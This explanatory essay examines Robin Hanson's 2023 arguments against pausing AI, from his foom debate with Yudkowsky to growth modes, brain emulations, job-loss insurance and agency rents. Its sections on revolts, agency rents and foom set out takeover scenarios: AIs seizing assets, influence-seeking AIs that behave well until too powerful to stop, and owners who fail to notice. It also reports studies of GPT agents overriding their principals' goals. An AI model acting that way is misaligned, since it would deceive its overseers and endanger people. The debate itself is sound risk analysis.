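# Robin Hanson's "What Are Reasonable AI Fears?" and the case against pausing AI

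## Hanson's views before 2023: the foom debate, brain emulations and growth trends

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, published the essay *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* in the online magazine Quillette on 14 April 2023, soon after thousands of people had signed a petition for a six-month halt to AI research. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had called for an indefinite worldwide shutdown. Hanson thought both demands misguided. The essay ranks fears about AI from those he finds most reasonable to those he finds most overwrought, in which AI destroys humanity. The fears he discusses include AI products that misbehave, sudden mass unemployment, AI revolts, and a slow drift of wealth and influence from people to machines. Several of these concern alignment, the match between what an AI system aims at and what its makers or users want.

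Much of the reasoning is older than the essay. Hanson had been modelling long-run economic growth since 1998 and arguing with Yudkowsky about sudden AI takeovers since 2008, and he had written a book about a society of copied human minds.

### The 2008 debate with Yudkowsky

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky had a long argument on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared, about how advanced AI would arrive. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts and the transcript of a live debate from 2011. "Foom" is their word for a scenario in which one AI improves itself so fast that it soon outmatches the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky imagined this taking weeks or hours rather than years. The AI in this scenario is an agent, which acts by itself over many steps towards a goal, rather than a tool, which answers when someone uses it.

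Yudkowsky's case started from the observation that, over the history of invention, whatever does the inventing has itself changed little. Natural selection produced human brains, which did not redesign natural selection. People then used their brains to build science but did not redesign the brain. An AI that could rewrite its own thinking procedures would be different, because its output would change the system that produced it.

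Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with a bond. An investor who spends the interest every year accumulates income in a straight line, y = mt, where m is a constant and t is time. An investor who reinvests it gets growth in proportion to what is already there, dy/dt = my, which gives an exponential, y = e^(mt). He used these equations to show that feeding output back into the process changes the kind of curve, though he did not think anyone could forecast a real AI from equations this simple. He also granted that many self-improving programs would stall. For example, a compiler that optimises its own code gets one boost in speed and then stops improving. He expected improvement either to fizzle or to explode, with only a very narrow range of cases in which an AI would advance at a pace people could follow.

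Hanson answered with the example of Douglas Engelbart, the engineer who invented the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build better computer tools, then using those to build still better ones. He led a skilled team on that plan for years, and in 1968 they demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. If any small group could have used its own tools to outpace everyone else, Engelbart's was a good candidate. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that powerful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

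Hanson also argued that feedback loops are common. A growing population produces more inventors, and cheaper transport opens larger markets, which make more kinds of production worthwhile. Growth theory has many such loops, but explosive growth is still rare. He pointed out that start-ups, too, usually have a coherent story about why their sales are about to take off.

Hanson still did not believe that change would be slow. Yudkowsky wrote at the time that Hanson, unlike most critics, objected to the "local" part of his claim rather than the "fast" part. Their disagreement therefore depended largely on whether AI projects could use each other's work.

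Yudkowsky thought AIs mostly could not share their improvements with each other. The AI designs of 2008 had little in common, and nobody could buy ready-made machine knowledge and add it to a new system. Even two AIs with the same design would form their concepts separately and, in effect, think in different languages. Improvements would then stay with the AI that made them and compound there.

Hanson expected the variety to pass. He wrote that new technologies first appear in a very wide range of styles and then converge, after which competitors work on small variations and can copy one another. He also argued from history that humans gained a vast lead over other animals because their innovations could hardly spread to other species. Farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads, since their neighbours could learn what they were doing. Hanson thought AI companies were much more like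 industrialists, because they share standards and suppliers and their secrets leak.

In 2023 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn went back through the debate and scored the predictions on which evidence had come in. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* has five that 1a3orn considered relatively easy to call:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of common-sense facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
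| Which comes first, AI or brain emulation? | AI | Emulation, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Can AI systems easily exchange what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do improvements in one project help the others? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |

1a3orn judged that Hanson had done slightly better overall. AI developers had converged on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer, so an improvement for one use often helped many others. Yudkowsky had been very wrong about computing power. In 2008 he guessed that a 1996 desktop computer might be enough to run a mind of roughly human ability, but the advances of the following years depended on enormous increases in hardware.

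The scoring is fair within its limits, but the sharing counted in Hanson's favor was among human engineers. 1a3orn acknowledged that AIs were not yet agent-like enough to trade knowledge with each other. The central mechanism of foom, an AI redesigning itself, had not yet been properly tested either.

The table also gives too little weight to one of Hanson's misses. He wrote that getting human-level intelligence by "feeding raw data into the right math-inspired architecture is pure fantasy", and large language models came close to doing that. In Hanson's defence, their data is a large share of everything people have written, and he had insisted that AI would need to inherit human knowledge in bulk. 1a3orn left the dispute over that need open, because AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go in 2017 without studying any human games, supports Yudkowsky's side.

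### Growth modes

Hanson's expectation of worldwide change rests on economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (written in 1998 and revised in 2000), he fitted curves to estimates of total world output going back two million years. A curve of continuous acceleration fit poorly, with an average error of 10 per cent, and reached infinity in 2004. Three successive exponentials fit much better, with an average error of 1.7 per cent. Hanson calls each exponential a growth mode, a long period in which output doubles at regular intervals. In his fit, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry.

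The actual world economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and the gap comes from how the model joins one mode to the next. If x and y are the outputs of the old and new modes, the combined output is (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a = 1, the two outputs add up. A large a makes the switch abrupt, and an a just above zero makes it very gradual. The best-fitting a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which complemented farming. On this reading, the industrial transition was still under way in 2000, and growth had not reached its full speed.

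Hanson then asked what another jump of similar size would do. If growth became a hundred times faster, the world economy's doubling time would fall from 15 years to about 55 days, and the economy would grow roughly a hundredfold in a year. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), Hanson put the past jumps at 60-fold to 250-fold and the next doubling time at a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Using the fitted doubling time of 6.3 years instead gives about nine days to five and a half weeks, which is closer to his figure.

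Two jumps are a small sample. Hanson checked the method by refitting his models to the data available up to 1900 and comparing their forecasts with the next century. His preferred model predicted 22-fold growth by 2000, while actual growth was 37-fold. It got the new doubling time almost exactly right but placed the transition forty years too late, so Hanson trusted the method more on the speed of growth than on dates. Estimates for the next transition range from 1976 to 2120, depending on what one assumes stays constant between growth modes.

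In a June 1998 message announcing the work, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson estimated the next doubling time at between one month and four years, a much wider and slower range than the one to three weeks he later preferred. His wording also became more careful. In the May 2000 revision, he wrote that the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, but he changed this to "could see" in the later version quoted in *a note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes.

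In *Foom Debate, Again*, a later restatement of his side, Hanson called the transitions to humans, farming and industry a "useful if weak" guide. He argued that dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over a few million years, but overall growth had suddenly sped up and stayed faster only three times. An AI's ability to redesign itself would be one more factor, and probably not enough by itself to cause another such change. The gains had also spread more equally with each transition. This is why Hanson could expect an economy that doubles in weeks and still doubt that one AI would take it over.

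Liron Shapira, who shares much of Yudkowsky's outlook, objected in March 2023 that nobody has a rule for when this sort of extrapolation applies. His example was whether a single 100-megaton bomb on New York would wipe out humanity. A sensible person would work out the energy released and the area destroyed, and would not argue from the fact that economic regimes have never changed within minutes. But we can only know that the growth record is irrelevant to the bomb by first working out what the bomb does, and by then we no longer need the record.

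Hanson replied that critics who call his rates arbitrary offer no other basis for estimating them, and only appeal to uncertainty and add further unlikely assumptions. Shapira's side answered that computer science does offer a basis, because designs that are very good at planning probably exist and are probably simple, so the path to the first of them need not be long. This is a reason to take a sudden jump seriously, but it does not give a rate. Hanson's method does, but it assumes that self-improving AI belongs in the same class as farming and industry, which is the point in dispute and which three past transitions cannot settle.

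### Ems

Hanson's candidate for the next jump was the brain emulation, or em, rather than AI in the usual sense. An em is a computer model of a particular human brain that thinks and acts as that person would. Engineers could make one without understanding how the mind works. They would scan a brain finely enough to record every part of every neuron, model how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones, and run the complete model on a computer.

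Hanson's book *The Age of Em: Work, Love and Life When Robots Rule the Earth* (2016) describes the society that might follow, and the IEEE Spectrum article outlines the economics. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages, so human labour is the scarce input in producing almost everything. The first em might cost billions of dollars, the first copy millions and the millionth copy thousands. Employers would train a few ems intensively and copy the best. The workforce would grow as fast as factories could make computers, and its cost would fall as computing got cheaper.

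Many ems would work in virtual offices. Others might have bodies a few millimetres tall, and billions of them could live in the volume of one skyscraper. Human wages could fall below what people need to live on, but people who owned land or shares would do very well, since their wealth would grow about as fast as the economy.

In the 2008 debate, Hanson used brain emulations to show how a technology could transform the world without giving one project control of it. He argued that once a project with a one per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars, dozens of groups would try. The leader would probably be no more than a year ahead, and the temptation to start selling would be hard to resist.

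Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts to the debate, thought this missed what copying makes possible. He argued that a government could scan a few loyal experts, run millions of copies at high speed, test their loyalty exhaustively and restore them from old files whenever their values began to shift. Hanson doubted that the copies would stay united, since twins fight and ideologues split into factions. He added that a firm seeking profit would choose people for their sanity and earning power. Shulman replied that no American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave such a project to a private firm. Shulman's objection is awkward for Hanson because it describes a local takeover that doesn't require anyone to invent a self-improving AI.

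In the Quillette essay, Hanson returns to ems to reassure readers. He writes that many AI fears assume AIs will be cheaper, more productive or more intelligent than humans. But ems may long remain the more cost-effective choice for many important tasks, and minds copied from people would then do much of the work that readers imagine going to something alien. Hanson offers this reassurance only to those who, like him, see ems as far more human than other kinds of AI.

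The argument also depends on ems arriving in time. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain uploading, which makes Hanson's position less relevant than it was in 2008. If ems arrive decades after capable AI, they won't help the people who lose their livelihoods in between.

### How soon Hanson expected AI

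Hanson thought human-level AI was far off. In 2008 he thought copying the brain offered the best chance of human-level machine intelligence within a century, and that the next growth jump might come around 2075. In an October 2011 comment on Econlib he again expected a big, sudden speedup within a century, but said the world was not close to it. In 2012 he used AI researchers' estimates of their progress to argue that human-level AI was at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

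He still held that view in September 2019, when he spoke to a research group for AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He thought the excitement at the time resembled that of earlier AI booms, each of which had its own astonishing demonstrations. He distrusted surveys in which researchers gave timelines of 40 or 50 years, because they gave roughly twice as long when asked when most people would lose their jobs. He expected progress to come in many small steps, and reasoned that a field that has taken decades to get halfway is very unlikely to cover the other half in the next five years.

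Hanson said his mind might be changed by examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, or by evidence that human brains differ from those of other primates in an important feature of their architecture. He also suggested tracking the automation of American jobs over time as a possible measure of AI progress.

In 2026 a reader of Hanson's blog commented that Hanson used to think such AI was decades if not centuries away but seemed to have changed his mind, and invited him to explain. Hanson replied that he had said nothing about timescales in his post.

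## The April 2023 essay: gradual loss of wealth and position to AI

Hanson's argument in the Quillette essay does not depend on when advanced AI arrives. He wrote in 2023 that AIs were still quite weak and had a long way to go before they would have a big economic impact. He expected that as they improved within the existing economy, the result would be something like ordinary capitalism, changing quickly but in many small steps.

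### Lawful competition

In the scenario Hanson considers most likely, many companies, non-profits and governments supply AIs, and the best AI in each field has several rivals that are about as good. Customers can leave a supplier whose AI misbehaves, and courts can make the supplier pay for damage, so suppliers have good reason to test and monitor their AIs. Makers and customers roughly choose the values an AI acts on, and they see those values in its everyday behaviour. If they get the values wrong, they suffer most of the harm themselves, so they have a reason to fix the problem if they notice it in time.

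Hanson compares the worst failures to military coups and to managers stealing from a firm's owners, which harm the organisation but usually don't threaten the rest of the world. Where an AI's failure could hurt outsiders more than its maker, he would extend liability law to cover the harm and perhaps require firms to carry insurance. Insurance matters because a firm can't lose more than it owns. A developer worth $1 billion has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount, but an insurer liable for all the damage would charge riskier developers more. Liability and insurance can only work if insurers and courts survive the harm.

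Hanson also relies on competition to deal with AI propaganda. Advertisers and game designers have outmatched individuals for decades, he argues, and people cope by listening to rival persuaders and trusting other teams to advise them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that a machine can learn by trial and error to win someone's vote, because the result is easy to measure, but not to help that person work out which vote would lead to the society they want. If the advisers people trust are AIs that learn this way, they may also persuade people rather than help them decide.

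### Owners of AI and everyone else

Hanson divides the world into three groups. Group A is the AIs. Group B is the people who own AIs or the things AIs need, such as hardware, energy, patents and land. Group C is everyone else, which today means almost everyone. If the groups save at similar rates and lose similar amounts to theft, A and B will grow richer relative to C as AI becomes more valuable, because they hold the things rising in value, while most people in C have mainly their labour to sell.

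As an invented example of how far the shares could move, suppose C starts with 60 per cent of all wealth and grows 2 per cent richer each year, while A and B's combined wealth grows 10 per cent a year.

| Year | Wealth of C | Wealth of A and B | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 6 | 68 | 71 | 49% |
| 20 | 89 | 269 | 25% |
| 40 | 132 | 1,810 | 7% |

After 20 years C is about 49 per cent richer than it was, but its share has fallen to a quarter. Much of the disagreement between Hanson and his critics is about which change matters more.

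In practice the groups overlap. A worker whose pension fund holds shares in chip makers belongs partly to B, and Hanson's remedy for sudden job loss would put many more people in that position.

### Sudden job loss

Hanson thinks a sudden switch to an AI-dominated economy is likely enough to be worth considering, though not the most likely outcome. After such a switch, almost everyone in group C would lose the ability to earn a living wage, and without enough charity most humans might starve. Hanson objects to the common proposal that governments tax AI activity and pay everyone a basic income, because AI activity may be spread very unevenly around the world, which would leave some governments with little to tax.

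Hanson prefers a form of insurance that he describes in his blog post *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*. An organiser first defines the event that triggers payment. Hanson suggests a fall in labour force participation from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent in under ten years, before a set date. The organiser then collects assets that should keep their value whether or not this happens, such as global index funds of shares, bonds and property.

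Next, the organiser splits each asset into two claims. One turns into the asset if the event happens, and the other turns into the asset if it doesn't. Exactly one of them will pay, so their prices should add up to the price of the whole. With F for the fund and E for the event:

p(F) = p(F if E) + p(F if not E)

Workers buy the claims that pay out if jobs vanish, perhaps a little at a time. Investors buy the claims that pay out if jobs survive, and so in effect sell the insurance. Suppose a $100 share of the fund is split into a $5 claim and a $95 claim. The worker who pays $5 gets the full share if jobs vanish, and can sell it to cover living expenses. The investor who pays $95 gets the full share if jobs survive and nothing if they vanish. Workers don't have to trust an insurer to find the money after a crisis, because the fund already holds the assets.

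The insurance's weak point is its trigger, because it might never pay out if most jobs disappeared over 15 years. People who couldn't afford claims would also need someone to buy them on their behalf, and Hanson mentions benefactors who might.

Hanson calls finding meaning without work a nice problem to have, and points out that wealthy elites have often found meaning in sport, art and intellectual pastimes. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on economic policy, would rather keep people employed than rely on cash payments, partly because workers with several job offers can demand better pay. Irwin and Brown report in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) that he wants to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services.

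So far, white-collar employment in the United States appears to be declining gradually rather than collapsing. Irwin and Brown describe *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, which helps workers adapt to AI. The country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the trend from 2005 to 2019 would predict, a shortfall of about 4.5 per cent. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers found that employers were hiring fewer people rather than laying workers off.

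The 1.5 million figure alone can't show that AI is responsible, since anything that slows hiring would add to it. The researchers say higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) gives a similar mix of causes, including cost-cutting by firms that expect gains from AI. The report's figures on entry-level hiring are better evidence, although industries that use AI widely may differ from the rest in other ways. In those industries, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average, while in the wider economy it barely changed.

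RAISE US also has a stake in the question. It started with more than $500 million to spend on new forms of education and training, and its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*).

The Nobel laureate economist Daron Acemoglu, who has long doubted the larger forecasts about AI, told Guggenheim (2026) in *AI & Tech Brief* that the speed-up around the start of 2026 had surprised him. He thought AI could definitely do 10 per cent of tasks or jobs within ten years and that the disruption would be huge, but he found it unrealistic that AI would do 40 or 50 per cent of entry-level jobs within a couple of years. The disruption he expects would fall far short of Hanson's trigger, so workers could suffer a great deal without the insurance paying anything.

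### Revolts

In the milder of the two kinds of AI revolt Hanson considers, AIs free themselves from their owners and leave most other property alone. He thinks humans would lose little from this. AIs are easy to copy, so their numbers would grow until an AI's wage barely covered the cost of running it. To take made-up figures, if an AI earns $1.05 an hour and its hardware and electricity cost $1, an owner who loses it is only five cents an hour worse off. People who own the hardware and the land keep their income. Hanson therefore advises against enslaving any AI that could plausibly resent it. He thinks the main danger is that people will be too afraid to let such AIs go free.

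This is more comforting for group B than for group C. A person with only labour to sell would compete with workers who accept $1.05 an hour. It is also unclear how AIs could grow rich, since workers on subsistence pay have little to save.

In the second kind of revolt, a coalition of AIs and their allies seizes other assets too, and most humans might die. Hanson points out that any group with a temporary majority of force could attempt this. For example, today's working adults could kill all the retirees and take what they own. He thinks fear of punishment and social disapproval, and the difficulty of coordinating a revolution, deter them more than kindness does. A first revolution would also make a second one easier, and those who started the first might be the targets of the second. He expects the same pressures to restrain AIs, and he expects people to design AIs that think roughly like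 humans, so that they fit into jobs made for humans.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses this argument in an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He thinks Hanson concludes too quickly that AIs trained to fit into the human economy will have values like ours. He also thinks Hanson assumes too readily that legal and social incentives will still protect humans once AIs have most of the hard power.

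Carlsmith doesn't develop the second point, but Hanson's example of retirees shows why it matters. Retirees are safe partly because police and soldiers protect them, and because most workers expect to retire. AIs will never become human, and if they staff the police and the army, humans will depend on some AIs to punish other AIs.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson by arguing that AIs may not naturally form a coalition. Smart people could in principle join together and defeat everyone else, but they don't see themselves as a group with shared interests. Future struggles for power might likewise have AIs on every side. Another commenter replied that unless many AIs are robustly aligned, the outcome for humans could be much the same. Divisions among AIs would make it harder for them to seize power together, but would protect humans only if some of the powerful AIs had a reason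 to side with us.

### Agency rents

In economics, an agent is anyone hired to act for someone else, called the principal. An agency rent is the extra gain an agent gets because the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does.

For example, suppose a project succeeds 80 per cent of the time if its manager works hard and 40 per cent of the time otherwise, and the manager would need $10,000 to be willing to work hard. An owner who could watch the manager would pay $10,000 for hard work and nothing for idling. An owner who sees only the result, and can't fine the manager for failure, has to offer a bonus b for success. The manager will work hard only if 0.8b − 10,000 is at least 0.4b, so the bonus must be at least $25,000. With that bonus, a manager who works hard receives $20,000 on average for $10,000 worth of effort, and the extra $10,000 is the rent.

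In the Quillette essay, Hanson accepts that AIs close to important decisions would probably collect such rents. Owners would have to limit these rents with incentives, as they do with human managers. He says economists have found no reason to expect the rents to grow as AIs become more intelligent than the people they work for.

Hanson had argued this in 2019 against Christiano's *What failure looks like*, which describes a catastrophe that can begin without a sudden takeover. In the first part of Christiano's account, machine learning makes society much better at reaching easily measured goals. Police might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and investors might grow richer on paper while losing real control of their companies. People fix these problems for a while, until the system becomes too complex for them to understand.

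In the second part, training produces some AIs that seek influence for its own sake. Such an AI would behave well at first, because good behaviour would help it gain influence. Giving more power to the AIs that seem nicest would favour those best at appearing so. Eventually a war or a serious cyberattack could set off a chain of failures in automated systems that humans couldn't recover from.

Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this would require agency problems far worse than any in the economics literature. He expected rents to grow roughly in proportion to activity, so an economy producing twice as much would lose about twice as much to its agents. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when agents can hide more, results are noisier, or agents can easily coordinate, but they have not found that smarter agents make them worse, other things being equal.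 Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, yet they produce only modest rents. Hanson imagined a twelve-year-old monarch choosing advisers, and doubted that the child would be worse off with more capable ones.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI?*, put Hanson's objection to Christiano, who said he didn't expect unusually large rents. He thought ordinary rents would be enough to make AIs collectively rich. Humans would probably be richer too, but they would have a smaller share of influence over the future and could lose badly in a conflict. Christiano compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict.

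Hanson's proportional rule fits this worry quite well. If AIs keep a steady fraction of what they produce, and come to produce nearly everything, they will end up with a great deal of wealth. Carlier and Davidson thought Hanson's reading of the original post was reasonable, because Christiano had not made clear that humans might stay better off in absolute terms.

They also doubted that the existing literature could settle the question. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. The economist Daniel Garrett told them it would be easy to write a model in which someone rewards an AI for cutting carbon emissions, unaware that one way of doing so would kill everyone. Garrett suggested that economists pay little attention to such cases because the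 conclusion follows so directly. We therefore can't learn much from the modest rents in standard models about an AI that finds a harmful option its owner never considered.

The review also finds that rents tend to rise when tasks are complex and hard to monitor, but that competition reduces them. AIs that are easy to copy could face a lot of competition.

In the comments on *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI?*, Hanson objected that real employers are often unaware of what their employees can do. He argued that if models that ignore this were missing a large part of real agency problems, economists would have had good reason to build better ones. He added that people can criticise any theory for depending on its assumptions, and that he had claimed only that the burden of argument falls on those who think AI is radically different.

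But the young monarch has courts and rival nobles to keep a treacherous adviser in check. Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019), argued that Hanson's case depends on institutions strong enough to restrain the agents, and they may not be strong enough to restrain advanced AI. Carlier and Davidson thought people would soon stop using AIs if they couldn't enforce contracts with them. That seems likely if the failures are visible and small, but much less likely if the AIs behave well until they are too powerful to stop.

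Phelps and Ranson later tested language models as agents in *Of Models and Tin-Men* (2023). They found that agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. GPT-3.5 adjusted more subtly to changes in who knew what, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to its earlier training. The conflict of interest is therefore real, but results from two models can't show how rents change with intelligence.

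*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) supports Hanson's view that economics is the right tool, but it starts from a more worrying position than his, citing recent evidence that AI agents acquire their own goals and are willing to deceive people to pursue them.

### Gradual disempowerment

Hanson writes that even if humans stay comfortable, they might no longer be central to running civilisation. If an AI economy grew far faster than ours, people could live through changes that would otherwise take thousands of years. Many critics find this outcome unacceptable even if the AIs earn their positions under the rules that now decide which humans are in charge. Hanson is much less troubled by it.

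In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use the title phrase to mean the loss of human influence as AI slowly replaces human labour and judgement, with no sudden takeover. They think this could end in human extinction. They start from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, though imperfectly. This is partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy and, less obviously, because these institutions need people to function. Labour has received about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumers, who mostly get their money from work, account for about 70 per cent of spending.

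If AI does the work, both kinds of influence weaken. Strikes don't put pressure on an employer who can use machines instead. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to ensure that its citizens are represented. Firms that keep humans in charge of decisions fall behind those that don't. Firms and workers may also stop investing in human skills that AI is likely to replace, which would speed up the replacement. Weak entry-level hiring in industries that use AI widely would be consistent with this but doesn't establish it.

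Kulveit and colleagues then argue that the losses reinforce each other. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on changing laws and public opinion, which makes further replacement easier. At first the disempowerment may be relative, with people growing richer while controlling less of the economy, like group C in the invented example above. It becomes absolute if AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials and people can no longer afford necessities.

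Hanson would agree with much of this. He also expects competition to spread AI without a plot, and he accepts that humans may lose their central position. But he assumes law and property will keep protecting people through the change. Kulveit and colleagues think law and property protect ordinary people partly because states and firms need those people, so the protection could fail just when people come to depend on it. For the same reason, they don't think it is enough to make each AI do what its designers intend.

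One of their co-authors, David Duvenaud, explained the worry to the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025, using the example of the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections, but most of the new wealth went to other people. As Duvenaud understands it, the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country grew much richer. This is awkward for Hanson's prediction that people who owned land or shares would do very well in an economy run by ems. Still, the aristocrats kept most of what they had, and they would have done better with shares in every industry, which Hanson's insurance would give people.

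Duvenaud estimates a 70 to 80 per cent chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100, but he calls the question of property rights one of the fuzzier parts of the story. He thinks people might live very well for a long time, with cheap goods and luxury apartments, while the machine economy keeps growing. The danger comes when a basic resource runs short. A family living on an acre of land might then seem selfish to a government that could use the land and energy to run millions of digital minds. The family would still hold the deed, but would have nothing to offer the people or machines it relied on to enforce its claim.

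## The April 2023 essay: why Hanson rejects a sudden AI takeover

The fear that Hanson leaves until last in the Quillette essay is foom, which he had been disputing with Yudkowsky since 2008. His account of it, which Panickssery (2023) quotes in *"What Are Reasonable AI Fears?" by Robin Hanson*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes to six assumptions:

1. An AI that is trying to improve itself finds a way to do so that is far faster than any earlier method.
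2. The method works across a very wide range of tasks.
3. It keeps working over many orders of magnitude of improvement.
4. The AI becomes an agent rather than a tool.
5. Its goals change radically while it grows.
6. Its owners, who test and monitor it, don't notice.

In this story, the AI kills everyone once people's atoms are more useful to its new goals than anything people can do. Hanson puts the probability at "much less than one percent". Technologies rarely advance in big jumps, improve abilities across the board, or stay secret inside one project for long, so he expects a technology that does all three to be rarer still. He also doubts that capable AIs naturally turn into agents, or that their values typically change much as they grow.

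Hanson had asked his 77,000 Twitter followers to choose their main AI fear, and most of those who answered chose foom. The poll is a fair guide to what his readers wanted him to address, but a poor guide to public opinion, because the respondents had chosen to follow someone known for arguing about foom and only some followers voted. One reader suspected that some people who expect a slower takeover had also chosen that answer. On the day the essay appeared, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults about extinction risk and other AI worries, and adjusted the answers to reflect the population. That method is better for measuring what the public fears, though no poll can establish whether foom is likely.

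### Lumpiness

Hanson's main evidence is about lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large jumps rather than many small steps. He argues in the Quillette essay that most innovation in human and biological history has been incremental. Even the industrial revolution and the computer age were fast without being lumpy, since single inventions rarely changed everything at once. *AI risk, again* (Hanson, 2023), a post from the month before, gives a reason why growth stays steady, which is that innovations are typically tiny compared with the world economy. An economy that doubles every 15 years grows by about 4.7 per cent a year. If a thousand equal innovations produced that growth, each would add less than 0.005 per cent, and a firm that owned ten of them would still be far from outgrowing the rest of the economy.

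Hanson had made a related point in 2019, when he told AI Impacts that a mind's ability comes largely from doing many small things robustly in complicated environments. If that is right, no single insight should make an AI much better at everything.

In a reply to two AI-risk researchers, reproduced in the post *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*, Hanson described the acceleration of human power as "lumpy, concentrated in big transitions". In 2023 he argued that large parts of the world took off together in those transitions, whereas foom requires a sudden jump confined to one place.

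Yudkowsky's best example of such a jump is the human brain. He argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that the differences between humans and chimpanzees are mostly algorithmic. If quadrupling the size of an early hominid's brain had been enough to produce a human, he reasoned, humans would have evolved sooner, because strong selection can change organ size quickly.

Two later books weaken this argument. In *The Secret of Our Success*, Joseph Henrich attributes human uniqueness mainly to the way people pass on knowledge. In *The Human Advantage*, Suzana Herculano-Houzel shows that large primates already need more than eight hours a day to find and eat enough food for the brains they have. The time needed for feeding may therefore have kept brains small even though bigger ones would have helped. These accounts remove a precedent for foom, but they don't rule out an AI finding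 an algorithm that evolution missed.

### Multiplying the assumptions

Hanson doesn't give a probability for each assumption. If all six were independent and each had a 40 per cent chance, the chance of all of them would be 0.4^6, or about 0.4 per cent. Even at 46 per cent each, it would be only about 1 per cent, so the scenario can be very unlikely without any single assumption being far-fetched. The result depends heavily on how many assumptions the scenario needs and whether they are independent, and critics have challenged Hanson on both.

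The table uses invented probabilities to show how much these objections matter.

| Assumption | All six, independent | Agency granted, goal change dropped | Speed also makes breadth and range likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much faster method | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Works across many tasks | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Works over many orders of magnitude | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| AI becomes an agent | 40% | Granted | Granted |
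| Goals change radically | 40% | Dropped | Dropped |
| Owners don't notice | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| **All together** | **0.4%** | **2.6%** | **10%** |

One reader of the essay argued that the AI's goals don't have to change, because they may be wrong before it starts to grow. The same reader thought agents already existed in April 2023, since a programmer could make one by calling a language model repeatedly. Liron Shapira argued that any superintelligent system that doesn't look like an agent will contain a part that does, and that a small modification would turn the system into one.

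The last column follows a comment by Vasco Grilo under Panickssery's post. Grilo thought sudden advances and broad ones were strongly correlated, because an AI that could improve itself would progress quickly. A method that makes an AI better at research could well help with many other tasks and keep helping for a long time.

These changes multiply the risk by 25, but they favour the critics. Dropping goal change assumes that the AI's goals are harmful from the start. The table also leaves out secrecy, one of Hanson's reasons for doubt. If rivals could copy the method, the first AI to find it wouldn't outmatch the rest of the world. Including secrecy at a probability of 40 per cent reduces the final figure from 10 per cent to 4 per cent, and including harmful initial goals, also at 40 per cent, reduces it to 1.6 per cent. That is still four times the figure in the first column and no longer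 "much less than one percent".

### Whether the owners would notice

In *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply to Hanson's March 2023 post, Shapira answered several objections by pointing to how capable the AI would be. Hanson had argued that foom violates how economic competition normally works, but Shapira thought a superintelligence could build its own economy from scratch. Hanson had also argued that an organisation run by AI would need to coordinate itself far better than large human organisations do, which Shapira thought a superintelligence would find easy.

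Hanson replied that this gets the order wrong. An AI becomes that much more capable than all the others only after it has foomed, so its superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and control its early growth.

Another participant said ordinary ignorance would explain it, because developers don't know what their models can do before or during training, or for some time afterwards, and they release them without robust tests. The participant cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had insulted and threatened users that February. Hanson answered that firms track revenue closely and would investigate if customers started leaving. But a misaligned AI would have no reason to drive customers away before it was ready to take over.

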